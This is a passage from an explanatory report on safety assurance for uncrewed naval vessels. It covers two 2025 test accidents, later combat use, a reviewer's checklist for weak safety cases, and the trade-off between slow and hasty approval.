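Two accidents in 2025 involved problems that ordinary mission trials can miss. Reuters reported in August that an uncrewed boat had stalled the month before during a US Navy test off California. While officials tried to fix a software problem, another uncrewed boat hit it, went over its deck and landed back in the water. The boats were made by two rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies. The Maritime Executive's *New video shows rare drone-on-drone boat collision off California* (2025) says the moving boat approached at high speed and apparently continued on its course afterwards.

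Some weeks earlier, in a separate test, an uncrewed BlackSea boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it. The support boat's captain fell into the water, was rescued and declined medical help. A Navy spokesperson told DefenseScoop that, according to a preliminary investigation, the uncrewed boat had received an "inadvertent command" that turned on its engine. The spokesperson did not answer when asked whether a person or a technical fault had sent the command. The unit paused its activities for a safety review and began to add safety procedures.

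A single anonymous source with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents resulted from a mix of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. The Navy and both makers declined to comment. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied software to control some of the vessels. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product, and the pause does not establish that its software was to blame.

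The two accidents are not enough to calculate a failure rate, because the reports omit the number of trials. Trials are also meant to find faults. But both accidents are relevant to the structure of a safety case. The boat that capsized its escort was under tow, a state that a team could easily leave out because the boat is not on a mission. The harbour vessel's case should include the claim that its engine cannot start under tow, and somebody should test this by sending the start command. The collision shows why stopping is a poor fallback if nearby vessels might not avoid a stopped boat. Testing each boat alone would not have shown how boats from two makers behave together.

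About a year later, both types were in use. Military Times' *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (2026) reports that in July 2026 US Central Command used three of Saronic's Corsair boats to strike a maintenance facility at Iran's Bandar Abbas naval base. It was the first time American forces had used sea drones in combat. On 17 July a Navy unit drove one of BlackSea's boats, carrying an explosive warhead, into a decommissioned warship off Hawaii. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Tests Out Drone Bomb Boat for the First Time* (2026) reports that the warhead left a substantial hole at the waterline.

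These events show that boats of both types can reach and hit a large target, but not whether anyone corrected the faults of 2025. They are also poor evidence that the boats can avoid other ships, which is nearly the opposite task. A reviewer of a harbour patrol should therefore give these events little weight.

### A reviewer's checklist

A reviewer rarely has time to read all the evidence. These questions are a quick way to find the weakest parts of a case:

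| Question | Sign of a weak case |
|---|---|
| Which modes did the trials cover? | Every mode has results, but nobody tested the changes between them |
| How did the system do in its worst conditions? | There is one average score, with no separate results for night, glare or jamming |
| How long do operators take to override it? | The team assumes that the operator will step in, but has never timed her |
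| How many trials were there, and what counted as a failure? | There are hours at sea but no count of failures, or the team defined failure afterwards |
| Which software version produced the results? | The results come from an earlier version, with no re-test |
| Who chose and marked the tests? | The supplier did both, or saw the test data beforehand |
| What happens outside the ODD? | An alarm sounds, but nobody has tested the journey home |
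| Did anyone try to defeat it? | All the other boats in the trials cooperated |
| Does the simulator match reality? | Nobody has compared it with trials at sea |
| What is the system replacing? | The comparison covers only the tasks that it does well |
| What went wrong? | The case lists no failures and no known weaknesses |

A good first question is what errors and weaknesses a model is known to have. The UK Ministry of Defence requires every model built for real use to come with this information, so a blank entry means either that the testing was too easy or that somebody left something out.

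The reviewer can then trace one important number back to the original records, such as the 80 metres at which the harbour vessel detects a swimmer at night. She should ask how many nights the trials lasted, whether the sea was calm, whether 80 metres was the average distance or the shortest, and what kind of dummy stood in for the swimmer. A heated dummy in a bright lifejacket is much easier for a thermal camera to pick out than a cold swimmer with only his head above water. If nobody can answer, the 80-metre figure has no reliable basis, and neither does the 7-metre-a-second speed limit that depends on it.

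### The costs of delay and haste

Slow assurance can lead to more deaths, as in the harbour example, where a 90-day delay in conflict added about 0.65 expected deaths. Enemies also adapt. Sofia and colleagues argue that in Ukraine, being able to update software quickly can influence battlefield outcomes within months. If approval takes a year, the approved version may no longer work against the enemy's latest jammer. CIMSEC's *Prototype Warfare* (2026), an opinion article, urges the US Navy to make operational experimentation normal, and notes that seven companies began testing uncrewed systems at sea that summer.

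GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, has warned that without rapid action the Navy "risks not meeting the fleet's urgent needs" for autonomous systems. According to The Maritime Executive's *GAO*, the causes of delay were changing leaders and priorities, competition for money with crewed ships and aircraft, and requirements that the Navy fixed before it had developed the technology. GAO did not list safety testing as a cause, and a navy could correct all the causes it did list without dropping any trials. The Navy agreed with the findings and in late 2025 moved about 200 projects into one organisation.

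The argument against haste is that when a commander accepts an untested risk, it is still borne by operators, support crews and civilians, who may not know about it. The captain of the capsized support boat was lucky. Haste can also cause delay. One of the 2025 accidents led to a safety stand-down, and the other was followed by an indefinite pause in a contract.

The amount of evidence needed depends on the decision. In peacetime, the harbour vessel would have to match a very safe crewed boat. In conflict, using the crewed boat results in an expected 0.0004 deaths an hour, so about 7,500 hours without a death would show at 95 per cent confidence that the autonomous vessel causes fewer. Ten vessels running day and night could complete those hours in about a month. Requiring the 300,000 hours from the peacetime calculation would probably lead to more deaths than it prevented. But the 7,500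 hours would have to take place in conditions like those of the conflict, and the comparison counts total deaths without considering who dies.

The case for speed is therefore stronger when the extra risk falls on people who would otherwise face the enemy than when it falls on swimmers and fishing crews. Either way, a navy can do much of the slow work before any conflict. Trials under jamming, timed override drills and contracts that give testers access to the training data all take months to arrange.
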